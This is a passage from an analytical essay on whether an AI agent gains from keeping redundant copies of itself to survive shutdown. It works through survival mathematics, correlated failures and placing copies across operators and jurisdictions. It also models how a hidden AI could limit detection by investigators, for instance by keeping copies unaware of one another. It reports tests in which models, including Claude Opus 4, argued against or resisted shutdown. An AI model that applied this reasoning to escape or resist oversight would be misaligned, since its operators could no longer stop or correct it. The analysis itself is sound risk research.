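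An instance cut off from the world is much like the unused backup, even though it is running and its goal is intact. It can't plant if it can't send a message or move a tool. Isolation wouldn't harm a system that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi and didn't care whether anyone read them. For most goals, though, Premise 2 needs the extra condition that whatever survives can affect what the goal is about.

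A successor with different weights and the same goal meets that condition, and by Bostrom's way of counting, it belongs to the same thread. It might even have the same character. *The Pando Problem* suggests that, with enough data, developers could probably recreate an AI character fairly faithfully by further training (fine-tuning) a different model on examples of that character. An agent that cared only about the forest should welcome a more capable successor that was equally committed to it.

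In Anthropic's tests, which used fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. Caring about its values would explain why it objected more to a successor with different values, but not why it objected to one that shared them. It may have doubted that successor's commitment to those values, as Omohundro would predict, cared about itself, or written what characters in such stories usually say, and the tests don't show which.

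Suppose an unrelated AI wants the same forest. *Model weight preservation* considers the idea that a mind persists through its continuants, the entities it causes to share most of its psychology. The unrelated AI isn't a continuant of the forester, but it could still achieve the forester's goal. It could even be a better safeguard than a copy, because every copy would share any hidden flaw in the forester's weights, while a system built by someone else might well not. The drawback is that the forester has to judge the other AI's commitment from the outside, so Omohundro's doubt fully applies.

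The LessWrong Wiki article on AI drives describes an extreme version of this case, in which two AIs have the same goal and the weaker decides to destroy itself so that the stronger can control the universe. This makes sense only if they compete for something, such as computing power, that the stronger would use better. Otherwise, two AIs working towards the goal are better than one.

Finally, some processes need no guidance once they are under way. Many sea creatures, for example, release thousands of eggs and do not raise their young. If the forest reaches the point where it reseeds itself, the agent has very little reason to survive or leave copies, though it has some because the forest could still fail. If the chance of failure is 2% and the agent could prevent half of such failures, staying around adds one percentage point to the forest's chance of success. Bostrom observes that an agent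 asked for only 32 paperclips might go on checking them indefinitely if it had nothing better to do. But if making copies has any drawback, a gain of one percentage point may not justify it. Premise 2 is therefore too strong in this case, because a self-seeding forest does not need a surviving agent.

### How many AIs are there?

Talk of an agent and its copies assumes that we can tell where one AI ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who accepts Claude's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI systems from other companies and a cluster of small open-source models. Some of these systems break the law by using other people's networks, and many of the systems no longer exist by the time investigators arrive. It isn't clear whether the user dealt with eighteen Claudes or one, or whether the other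 systems were separate agents or parts of the same one.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to deter AI systems directly, and they argue that this requires counting agents by their goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, and the law must treat them as two agents. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on. The law should then treat them as one agent and punish both. This is close to Bostrom's counting by teleological threads, but gives it a practical use.

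What counts as a shutdown depends on the same facts. If all the instances of a model share one set of goals, then after a single conversation ends, many others can still pursue them. If each conversation has its own goal, taken from its user's request, then ending it ends an agent, and a million other conversations may continue without pursuing that goal. Arbel and colleagues draw the same conclusion about escape. If a copy of the weights reaches the open internet, the agent may not have escaped, because it may also consist of memories, instructions and helpers that stayed behind.

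Counting by goals is difficult in practice. A developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Over time, someone may replace every part of a long-running system, which makes it unclear whether it is still the same system. Researchers also can't yet read goals reliably from a model's weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. *The Pando Problem* compares the situation to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Felling one trunk can be seen as killing a tree or as trimming a much larger organism. The essay suggests that we could likewise count AIs by conversation, model, model family or character, depending on the purpose of the count.

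Goals that refer to the agent itself create a further problem. Suppose two copies each have the goal "that I play chess". To decide whether they share a goal, we have to know whether "I" covers both of them, but that is what we were trying to settle by counting goals. Bostrom's threads work well for agents that want there to be more chess, but if agents want to play it themselves, we need some other way to identify each agent before we can compare their goals.

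An operator who wants to stop the forest project might end a conversation, stop an instance, withdraw the model from service or delete its weights. None of these stops the project if the agent has recruited other systems to continue it. A count of weight files can therefore understate the agent's redundancy by leaving out those systems. The count can also overstate redundancy by including files that nobody will run or copies instructed to pursue a different goal.

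### Backups and the reason to resist

As the previous section showed, an agent without a copy gains (*g* − *f*)(*A* − *B*) by interfering with its shutdown button, where *g* and *f* are the chances of a press without and with interference, and *A* and *B* are how well the goal fares with and without the agent. With a copy that takes over successfully with probability *s*, the gain is

(*g* − *f*)(*A* − *B*)(1 − *s*).

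Two things must go right for the copy to succeed. Let *r* be the chance that it starts and can act, and *t* the chance that it then pursues the agent's goal, so that *s* = *rt*. Assume for simplicity that a copy with some other goal is useless but harmless. With the earlier figures (*g* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1, *A* = 100, *B* = 0), the gain from interfering is 40(1 − *s*):

| The instance's situation | *s* | Gain from interfering |
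|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0 | 40 |
| A backup that nobody will start | 0 | 40 |
| A backup with *r* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.6 | 0.57 | 17.2 |
| A backup with *r* = 0.95 and *t* = 1 | 0.95 | 2 |
| The same backup, but the goal is "that I play chess" | 0 | 40 |

A backup therefore gives an instance less reason to resist only if the instance expects the backup to start, trusts it, and has a goal that the backup can serve. The relevant value of *r* is its value after someone has pressed the button. If operators who stop this instance usually go on to delete its backups, *r* may be close to zero, and the agent has almost as much to gain from resisting as if it had no backup. An instance that accepts its own shutdown may not accept the end of the whole system.

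There is some experimental evidence that models respond to whether copies of them exist. In shutdown tests that Arbel and colleagues discuss, Palisade Research added a warning to the prompt that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again if the computer shut down. Models that had already resisted shutdown then resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But Palisade also told the models that they would never run again, and that alone might have increased resistance. The warning might also have prompted the models to act out a familiar kind of story. Thorstad is cautious about the tests in general and thinks that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

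By the same reasoning, confining an AI seems to give it the motive for self-defence that its keepers feared. An AI running on thousands of computers can ignore the loss of any one of them, much as a person ignores the death of a few skin cells. If people keep switching the computers off, each one that remains matters more, until the AI has a strong reason to fight for the last few. A partly confined AI might therefore be the most dangerous kind.

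The argument is right that each copy matters more to the goal when there are fewer others. But a capable agent wouldn't wait until only a few copies were left before resisting. Someone who ignores a few dead skin cells will still see a doctor about a spreading rash, and an AI could likewise treat the first deliberate shutdowns as a sign of more to come. Operators also shouldn't be much reassured when a widely dispersed AI doesn't resist, because the reason is that switching off a computer no longer stops it. An AI on a single machine has more reason to resist but fewer means of doing so. Operators could remove some of that reason by keeping backups themselves, as Anthropic does, but only if the AI believed that the operators might one day start them.

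An agent whose goal refers to the agent itself has the same reason to resist being switched off however many copies of it exist. An instance that wants to play chess itself loses as much by being switched off when a thousand copies are running as when there are none.

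## How much safety each extra copy adds

Premise 4 holds that extra copies with independent fates lower the chance that none survives. Sandberg and Armstrong give the mathematics. Suppose each copy has a probability *µ* of dying in any one period, whatever happens to the others. The period can be a day, a year or any other fixed length. If there are *N* copies, counting the original, the chance that they all die in the same period is

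*µ*ᴺ.

Suppose an agent keeps *N* copies of itself, and each copy independently fails with probability *µ* in each period. If at least one copy survives, the agent rebuilds the rest before the next period begins. Its chance of lasting *T* periods is therefore (1 − *µ*ᴺ)ᵀ.

The values in this and the following worked examples are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of the danger to a real AI system. If *µ* = 0.1, an agent with one copy has about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods. With two copies the chance is 90%, and with three it is 99%. The second copy adds 56 percentage points, the third adds 9, and a fourth would add less than one. The forester from the earlier example, with a 5% risk each year, had a 21% chance of lasting thirty years with one copy. Two copies would raise that to 93% and three to 99.6%.

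These figures hold only if one surviving copy can keep pursuing the goal and rebuild the others, and if that copy still has the right goal.

### Replacing the copies that die

Much of this safety comes from rebuilding lost copies. Suppose the agent makes three copies and never replaces any. Each has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, so the chance that at least one does is 72%, well short of the 99% with rebuilding. Five copies would raise it only to 88%, and the agent would need eleven to match three copies that it rebuilds.

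*Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies* (Altman and Landau, 2019) found the same pattern in much more detailed simulations of a library that keeps copies of its digital documents on several independent servers. In the simulations, disks decay, server companies go out of business, and occasionally a recession, a war or a government disables several servers at once. Documents were safer with three copies that the library checked and repaired once a year than with five that it never checked. With five copies and yearly checks, the documents survived for more than a century across the whole plausible range of disk quality.

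Yearly checks worked less well once the servers could disappear. Five copies then lasted thirty to a hundred years only if servers had a half-life of at least eight to ten years, which Altman and Landau consider optimistic. The library could make up for shorter-lived servers by checking more often and keeping more copies.

In their model, the library learns that a server is gone only when it checks. An AI with scattered backups would be in the same position. Some instance would have to keep track of the backups and replace the missing ones, and an agent that hid its backups too well to reach them would lose most of the benefit of replacement. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how often they are checked.

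### Why a fixed number of copies eventually fails

Three copies with *µ* = 0.1 have a 0.1% chance of all dying in any one period. This risk stays the same every period, so the agent has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand periods and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. At this level of risk, each extra copy makes the agent last ten times as long on average, but no number of copies makes it last forever.

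An agent facing a constant risk has a chance of surviving forever only if its number of copies keeps growing. *Survival Strategies* shows that one extra copy per period is enough. If each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year, and the owner starts with one drive, adds another each year and rebuilds any that fail, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever.

Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth will do. Let the number of copies in period *t* be *N*(*t*) = logₐ(*t*), where *a* is a number between 1 and 1/*µ*. An agent following this rule adds one copy each time its age multiplies by *a*. The proof takes five steps:

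1. The chance that all the copies die in period *t* is *µ* raised to the power logₐ(*t*). By the rules of logarithms, this equals 1/*t*ᵇ, where *b* = log(1/*µ*)/log(*a*).
2. Because *a* is smaller than 1/*µ*, *b* is greater than 1.
3. When *b* is greater than 1, the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ᵇ + 1/3ᵇ + … has a finite total. After some period, the terms still to come therefore add up to less than 1.
4. The chance of losing every copy at some point after that period can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate periods. It is therefore less than 1, which leaves some chance that it never happens.
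5. The agent also has some chance of getting as far as that period, provided it always has at least one copy. Multiplying the two chances gives a chance of surviving forever that is greater than zero.

With *µ* = 0.1 and *a* = 5, the rule gives about four copies after a thousand periods and eight after a million. Each stretch of the agent's life is five times as long as the one before, but each period in it carries a tenth of the risk, so the total risk per stretch halves each time. If *a* were 20, each stretch would be twenty times as long as the one before, so the total risk would double each time and the agent would be certain to die eventually.

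The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the formula gives the agent no copies in the first period, and it could not survive. Sandberg and Armstrong note that adding a fixed number to the formula doesn't affect the result, so we can add 1. An agent that starts with one copy and adds others at periods 5, 25, 125 and so on has about a 44% chance of surviving forever. If it starts with three and adds copies on the same schedule, the chance is about 99%, and after a million periods it has only eleven copies.

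Most agents don't need to survive forever. Over a finite horizon of *T* periods, the chance of losing every copy is at most *T* × *µ*ᴺ. If *µ* = 0.1, the agent needs five copies to keep this chance below 1% for a thousand periods and eight for a million, which is one more copy for each tenfold increase in the horizon.

A fixed number of copies can also last forever if the danger fades over time. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a risk that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. A single copy would still be certain to be lost eventually, because the risks add up without limit. With two copies, the chance of losing both together shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², and those chances add up to a finite total. An agent that can keep making its surroundings safer may therefore never need a third copy.

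Growth this slow requires little copying, although the paper's formula for the rate seems to contain a slip. Sandberg and Armstrong ask by what factor *R* the agent must multiply its copies each period to replace the dead ones and stay on schedule. They give

*R* = logₐ(*n* + 1) / (*µ* logₐ(*n*)),

where *n* is the period. This applies *R* to the fraction *µ* that died. Only the surviving fraction, 1 − *µ*, can serve as a source of new copies, so the denominator should be (1 − *µ*) logₐ(*n*). As printed, *R* falls towards 1/*µ*, which is 10 when *µ* = 0.1. Each survivor would have to become ten copies every period just to keep the number steady. With the correction, *R* falls towards 1/(1 − *µ*), or about 1.11, which is what we should expect: if one copy in ten dies, nine survivors have to make one replacement between them. The printed version also implies that safer copies need more copying,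 since it gives a factor of 100 when *µ* is 0.01. The same slip recurs where the paper discusses correlated risks. It doesn't affect the proof, and correcting it makes a long life cheaper than the paper suggests.

### Risks that all the copies share

The arithmetic so far assumes that copies fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-mode failures, also called common cause failures, can "violate the effects of redundancy". The simplest way to include them in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model, which treats a fixed share of each component's risk as common to all the components.

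Suppose that 0.01 of the 0.1 is a shared risk, such as an order that would stop every copy. The remaining risk is separate for each copy, and any single copy still has a 10% chance of dying in each period. The chance of lasting ten periods is then:

| Copies | All risks independent | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90.4% |
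| No limit | approaches 100% | cannot pass 90.4% |

The ceiling is 0.99 to the power of 10, the chance that the shared event never happens. Two fully independent copies achieve exactly the same figure, so in this example a million copies that share a tenth of their risk are no safer than two that share none. Halving the shared risk to 0.005, with each copy's total risk unchanged, would raise the figure for three copies from 90% to 94%, a larger gain than any number of extra copies could provide.

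A constant shared risk also rules out indefinite survival. *Survival Strategies* gives the example of a giant comet hitting the planet, and points out that if the risk is ε per period, the chance of lasting *n* periods can't exceed (1 − ε)ⁿ. This limit shrinks towards zero however fast the copies multiply.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to dominate in reality. They write that once there are enough copies, the chance of losing them all through separate accidents becomes minuscule, and adding more brings no further advantage. In the table, the shared event already accounts for about 93% of the remaining risk with just three copies.

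Some common-mode risks come from the backup scheme itself, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces dead copies. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent systems to do this, with a higher-level system to replace any that fail. Altman and Landau discuss attackers who take over some of the auditors, the systems that check the copies. Tolerating *s* corrupted auditors requires at least 3*s* + 1 auditors in total, so a scheme that must withstand two needs seven, which may be more than the number of copies it protects.

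Often some copies share a risk that the others don't. In a toy example of Sandberg and Armstrong's, a fraction *r* of *M* copies survive or fail together, while the rest are independent. The chance of losing them all is *µ* to the power 1 + (1 − *r*)*M*. If eight of an agent's ten copies are in one building that can fail as a whole, those eight count as one, and the agent is as safe as with three independent copies. The number of copies it needs still grows only logarithmically with time, because clustering just multiplies that number by a constant.

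Correlated failures can greatly reduce the safety each extra copy adds. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues studied a year of failures in Google's main storage system and found that about 37% of machine failures came in bursts that hit at least two machines almost simultaneously. They then estimated how long a piece of data would stay available on average, both with these bursts and with the same number of failures occurring independently. With independent failures, adding a third copy multiplied this time by about 2,700, and adding a fifth multiplied it by about 3,300. With the bursts, the factors were 46 and 17.

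A factor of 17 is still a large gain from one extra copy, so these data don't show that a fifth copy is wasted. But the formula that assumes independent failures overstated the average time for five copies by a factor of more than three million. Most of the outages were temporary, whereas the redundancy argument is about copies that are permanently lost.

The placement of copies mattered as well as their number. Ford and colleagues estimated that two copies in each of two data centres would stay available about 77 times as long as four copies in one. They assumed that the two centres shared nothing that could fail, such as a power plant.

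Faster repair is a less reliable remedy. Altman and Landau say that detecting dead servers quickly is the main protection against correlated failures. When their simulated shocks destroyed three servers at a time, eight copies with weekly checks might keep the collection safe, but even nine with monthly checks could not. Yet when Ford and colleagues allowed for correlated failures in one storage scheme at Google, cutting recovery time by 90% reduced unavailability by only 6%. The two results are compatible because quick repair helps only when enough copies survive the first shock. If a shock destroys three of eight copies, quick repair restores the full number before the next shock arrives, but the large bursts of failures at Google could take too many copies at once.

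An agent would also find it hard to estimate from experience how likely its copies are to fail together. In *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006) tested grouping machines that had tended to fail together and spreading data across the groups. The groups were quite stable, and about 99% of later failures affected three or fewer of them. But the spreading barely improved availability, because the remaining 1% of failures caused most of the downtime and followed no pattern visible in the earlier record. An agent whose copies had never failed together could easily conclude, wrongly, that they were independent.

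### When one survivor is not enough

Some goals need more than one working copy. The forester may have three sites that each need a copy on the ground, or its copies may act only by majority vote, to guard against one that has gone wrong. Suppose an agent with three copies needs at least two to survive each period. With *µ* = 0.1 and independent risks, the chance that fewer than two survive is 2.8% per period, compared with a 0.1% chance of losing all three. The agent's chance of lasting ten periods is therefore 75%, rather than the 99% it would be if one surviving copy were enough.

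Correlated failures reduce the safety that each extra copy adds. Nath and colleagues compared schemes that split data into pieces and need a certain number of them to reconstruct the original. When half the pieces had to survive, tripling their number from 20 to 60 cut unavailability by a factor of only about three. When any four pieces were enough, the benefit of adding more did not fall off in this way. This is because a scheme that needs half its pieces needs more survivors as it grows, so large failures remain dangerous.

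Correlated failures can reverse which storage scheme is better. When failures were independent, storing data as sixteen pieces, any eight of which were enough to recover it, worked far better than keeping four whole copies, any one of which was enough. But with the correlated failures that Nath and colleagues took from real records, data kept as four whole copies was unavailable only about a hundredth as often as data stored in pieces.

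The redundancy argument is stronger when one surviving copy is enough, as it may be for an agent that can rebuild everything from a single backup. But if the agent's plans depend on a hundred instances working together, one surviving file keeps success possible but preserves little of the progress.

### When to stop making copies

Premise 5 compares the benefit of another copy with its cost. Let *V* be the difference to the agent's goal between having a survivor at the end of the period and having none. With *n* independent copies, the chance of losing them all is *µ*ⁿ, and with one more it is *µ*ⁿ⁺¹. Subtracting the second from the first gives the reduction in risk, so the next copy is worth making as long as

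*V* × *µ*ⁿ × (1 − *µ*) > cost.

The cost of a copy covers making, running or storing, checking and replacing it for one period, plus the value of whatever else the agent could have done with those resources. If *V* = 1, *µ* = 0.1 and each copy costs 0.001, the second copy is worth 0.09 and the third 0.009, both well above the cost. The fourth is worth 0.0009, slightly less than it costs, so the agent stops at three.

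Under the rule, the resources each copy uses don't affect the agent's strength. But if the copies must share a fixed stock of computing power or money, each extra one also weakens the others.

If 0.01 of each copy's 0.1 risk of loss is common to all the copies, the agent still stops at three. A fourth copy would lower the risk of losing them all by about 0.0007, while removing the shared risk would lower it by about 0.01, almost fifteen times as much. An agent with three copies should therefore look for ways to make them more independent before adding a fourth.

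Copies can also add to the shared risk. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups could become a tempting target for terrorists. For an AI whose operators don't want it to copy itself, every hidden copy is another chance of discovery, and discovery could start a search for the others. Suppose each additional copy raises the chance that someone finds and deletes them all by 0.001 per period. When *V* is 1, that lowers the agent's expected value by 0.001 per copy, so the agent would stop at three even if copies used no resources.

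A longer horizon increases *V*, because an agent that dies now loses everything it could have done later. Making *V* a thousand times larger in the first example raises the stopping point from three copies to six, and making each copy a thousand times cheaper has the same effect. For the thousandth copy to be worthwhile at *µ* = 0.1, *V* would have to exceed the cost by a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁹. The number of copies responds much more strongly to the risk that each one faces. With *V* = 1 and independent risks, the agent stops at:

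| Chance that a copy dies in one period | Each copy costs 0.001 | Each copy costs 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 copies | 3 copies |
| 0.1 | 3 copies | 6 copies |
| 0.5 | 9 copies | 19 copies |
| 0.9 | 44 copies | 110 copies |
| 0.99 | 230 copies | 917 copies |

The mathematics therefore supports making a few copies under a wide range of conditions. It supports making many only when copies are very fragile, cost extremely little or are needed for an enormously long time. Unless the risk is also high, the best number of copies rises only slowly as the period lengthens or the cost falls. But if a copy is almost certain to die within the period, it may not be worth making. For example, at a cost of 0.001 per copy, an agent should make none if each has a 99.95% chance of dying.

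Altman and Landau reach similar numbers for libraries using a different method. They recommend five copies for all but the most dire circumstances and seven or eight for very severe upheavals, provided the library checks some of its documents every week. Their worst simulated shocks destroy three servers at once, so a library with eight copies always has some left after the first shock. The simulations don't cover an authority that could reach all eight.

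Ord's scenario of thousands of backups on insecure computers belongs near the bottom right of the table. Each backup takes almost no resources to make and could vanish whenever someone wipes or replaces the machine. At a 99% risk of loss per period, only about nine of 917 copies would survive on average. Those nine would have to make about 900 new copies before the next period, and people might well notice. The backups might also not be fully independent, since one security update could remove them all if they relied on the same software flaw.

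## What makes infrastructure independent of any single authority

A security update that wipes out thousands of backups is a single event, even if the backups are in thousands of different places. Sandberg and Armstrong, whose arithmetic relies on independent copies, admit that achieving independence is "in practice a very hard problem". Copies of an AI system can share at least five things:

- Site: the building, and the region around it that one fire, flood or earthquake could strike.
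- Operator: the company or person who runs the computers and can switch them off.
- Jurisdiction: the courts and governments that can give the operator binding orders.
- Supply: the money that pays for the computers and the electricity that runs them.
- Technical make-up: the chips, software and weights. A flaw in one of these affects every copy that has it, and a method that detects one copy can detect the others.

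A rough way to measure independence is to ask how few decisions would stop every copy.

### Four arrangements

The table gives rough grades for independence in four ways of placing identical copies.

| Arrangement | Site | Operator | Jurisdiction | Supply | Technical make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distant data centres of one cloud company | High | None | Low | Low | None |
| Two companies in one country | High | High | None | Medium | Low |
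| Computers in two rival states | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| An openly published model held by thousands of users | High | High | High | High | Low |

A cloud company's three data centres may each have their own generators, but one customer account pays for the copies in all three. Putting one centre abroad only partly helps, because the company's home government can still give orders to its head office.

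If an agent runs copies with two companies in one country, either both companies must decide to shut them down or one government must order them to. The agent may still fund both accounts from the same source, and both companies may draw on the same electricity grid.

If copies of an AI run in two rival states, no single court can order both operators to shut them down. Both governments would have to act, and they may not believe each other's account of the danger. Someone still has to pay for hosting in both states, and either government might notice or block a payment that crosses the border between them.

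If thousands of people hold copies of an openly published model, too many of them would have to decide to delete it for its removal to be practical. But those people aren't committed to the agent's goal. They can delete their copies, retrain them or give them other instructions, and most will never ask a copy to restore a forest. This arrangement therefore satisfies Premise 2 worst, since what survives may not pursue the goal, even though it satisfies Premise 4 best. It also depends on a developer deciding to publish the weights, and the agent may have no say in that.

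None of these arrangements makes the copies much more independent technically, because every copy has the same weights. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The affected organisations had different buildings, owners and governments, but they depended on the same product. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra argues that the internet is hard to take over because its millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. Identical copies of an AI lack that protection. An agent could vary its copies to avoid shared flaws, but this might also change the goals they pursue.

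### Can one authority really stop a system?

Under premise 3, one decision can end a system that is under one authority. This is less certain when the authority is a government. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which the United States concludes that an AI system has escaped its deployer's control and that its electricity must be cut. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could do this both swiftly and lawfully. Officials might not know which building the system was in. Backup generators could keep it running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. It is also unclear which officials have the legal power to act. If the companies involved didn't stop the system voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option would be to go through the courts.

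A government can therefore have final authority over a system and still be unable to stop it in time. An agent in a single country is thus somewhat safer than Premise 3 suggests, at least for a while, so a second copy abroad is less valuable.

Operators are a more immediate threat to the agent. A company that runs a system on its own computers can stop it without going to court, if it notices a problem and is willing to act. But the decision may not belong to one person. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down an AI that is part of a company's business software. There may also be no single machine to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull".

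The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July 2026, would strengthen Premise 3 by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A more effective switch gives an agent trying to avoid being stopped more reason to have a copy beyond the switch's reach, unless the same measures also make the copy less likely to succeed.

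An AI that moves to another operator's hardware can escape its developer's authority without necessarily becoming independent of every authority. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, describes to Gulf News an AI that finds a way to run on another provider's hardware. He says its developer could no longer turn it off, and nobody else would, because either the AI pays for the service itself or the people paying don't know it is there. But if the AI pays its own bills, the operator can still close its account, and if it is hidden, it is safe only until somebody notices it.

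### Why opponents are different from accidents

Keeping copies in separate data centres protects a rogue AI less against an investigator than against an earthquake, because an investigator who finds one copy will probably look for the others.

In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss very durable institutions run by AI. They claim that if such an institution spread its information, AI systems and other resources across the Earth, only "global catastrophes or intelligent action" could destroy it. Dispersal protects well against most natural disasters, because few are global. For protection against intelligent action, they suppose that the institution has uncontested economic and military dominance, and can watch possible rivals closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a competing power. An AI that hides its copies because its operators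 would delete them has no such dominance. Intelligent action is the main danger to this AI, and scattering the copies is only a partial defence.

Regular checks and replacements protect copies from accidents, but they can expose the copies to opponents. Each check is a message between two copies, and each replacement needs a transfer, a computer and perhaps a payment, all of which leave traces. An investigator who finds one copy might leave it running to see what it contacts.

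A simple model shows how detection changes the arithmetic. Suppose that in each period, every copy has a 10% chance of accidental loss and a separate 2% chance that someone discovers and deletes it. Once someone has discovered any copy, a search for the rest begins, and it finds them all with probability *h*. With *N* copies, the chance that a search begins is

1 − 0.98ᴺ,

which rises with every copy the agent makes. If the search fails, only accidents and separate discoveries threaten the remaining copies. The chance of losing everything in one period is then:

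| Copies | *h* = 25% | *h* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 21.7% | 0.87% |

When *h* is 25%, three copies are safest, and 32 or more are less safe than one. Reducing *h* to 1%, perhaps by making sure that no copy holds records of the others, makes three copies about seven times as safe but raises the best number of copies only to four.

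Sandberg and Armstrong consider risks that depend on the number of copies, and note that large collections of backups may attract attack. They show that an agent can often compensate for such risks with a modest number of extra copies, provided the total risk still falls towards zero as the copies increase. Their result doesn't apply to this model, because here the total risk rises towards *h*.

The model assumes that a search either finds everything or finds nothing more. That would be roughly true if the copies shared a payment account or a central list. The assumption is less plausible for a thousand copies with no link between them, since investigators would have to find each one separately. Suppose the investigators, after the first discovery, have a 90% chance of finding each remaining copy. The chance that they discover at least one copy and then find all the rest is 4.8% with three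 copies, 7.2% with ten and only 0.003% with a hundred. An agent in this position would do best with a great many copies, though ten would be worse than three.

The copies' technical make-up can reverse this conclusion. If the copies are identical and one detection method finds each of them 99.9% of the time, the figure for a hundred copies rises from 0.003% to 79%. How well many copies protect the agent against an opponent therefore depends on whether the opponent can reliably recognise them and can check every machine where one might be. Rival jurisdictions help the agent mainly by preventing the opponent from checking everywhere.

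### How concentrated the computing is

A few companies own most of the hardware suitable for large AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five have their headquarters in the United States. The estimate doesn't cover every owner, and it compares chips by their maximum speed, which is an imperfect measure of their usefulness.

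Many frontier developers rent the machines they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A model running on rented hardware is under at least two authorities, the developer and the cloud company. Either could stop it, so the second authority adds a point of failure. Having several authorities would protect the agent only if each copy answered to a different one.

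There is plenty of computing outside the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI notes, but much of it belongs to the same cloud companies. How much this concentration limits a dispersed AI depends on how many instances it wants to run. If one instance needs eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a handful of instances could run almost unnoticed among the millions of chips now in use. A million instances would need eight million H100s, which is more than the five developers Epoch AI studied (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used together at the end of 2025. Their combined computing was equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s, based on the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates.

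John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that AI agents would need human help to greatly increase their access to computing, because advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly take over the internet, but it is a weaker objection to the redundancy argument, because an agent that only wants to survive can wait, running on a few machines or stored on a disk. Limited computing would be a much bigger problem for an AI forester that has to direct work on many sites at once.

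Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. The average gap is comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A model that was close to the frontier a few months ago may therefore already have been copied by more people than any authority could reach. The weights of the newest closed models stay with their developers and cloud providers unless someone leaks or steals them, so an agent based on one can't rely on publication to spread its copies.

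### Who can act when no single authority can

Even if no single authority can stop every copy, several may be able to do it together, as they have with ordinary malicious software. On 27 January 2021, Europol announced that authorities from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, had taken control of the network behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malicious software on victims' computers. The US Department of Justice estimated that Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers. The authorities removed it from infected machines in April 2021, but researchers found it spreading again that November.

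Emotet's victims were in many countries and had no common owner. But their computers took instructions from a few hundred servers, so the network was much less redundant than one would expect from the number of infected machines. A group of AI copies that each had the full weights and goal would have no central servers to seize, and would presumably be harder to stop. Emotet's return also shows that a joint operation can take down a network but leave the people and code that could rebuild it.

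In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzed what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control acquire money and computing power and use them to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large. After consulting specialists, it concluded that agents with enough skill could probably hide most of their computing sites from the authorities. This conclusion assumes agents that can do all this competently, which takes much more than the ability to copy a file.

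METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than some other threats. There is a good case for that ranking, because a scattered population has to find its own chips and money while people search for it, whereas a system misbehaving inside a developer's data centres already has both. In its 2026 assessment of AI companies, quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that agents of early 2026 could not have made a large internal rogue deployment robust against a determined shutdown effort.

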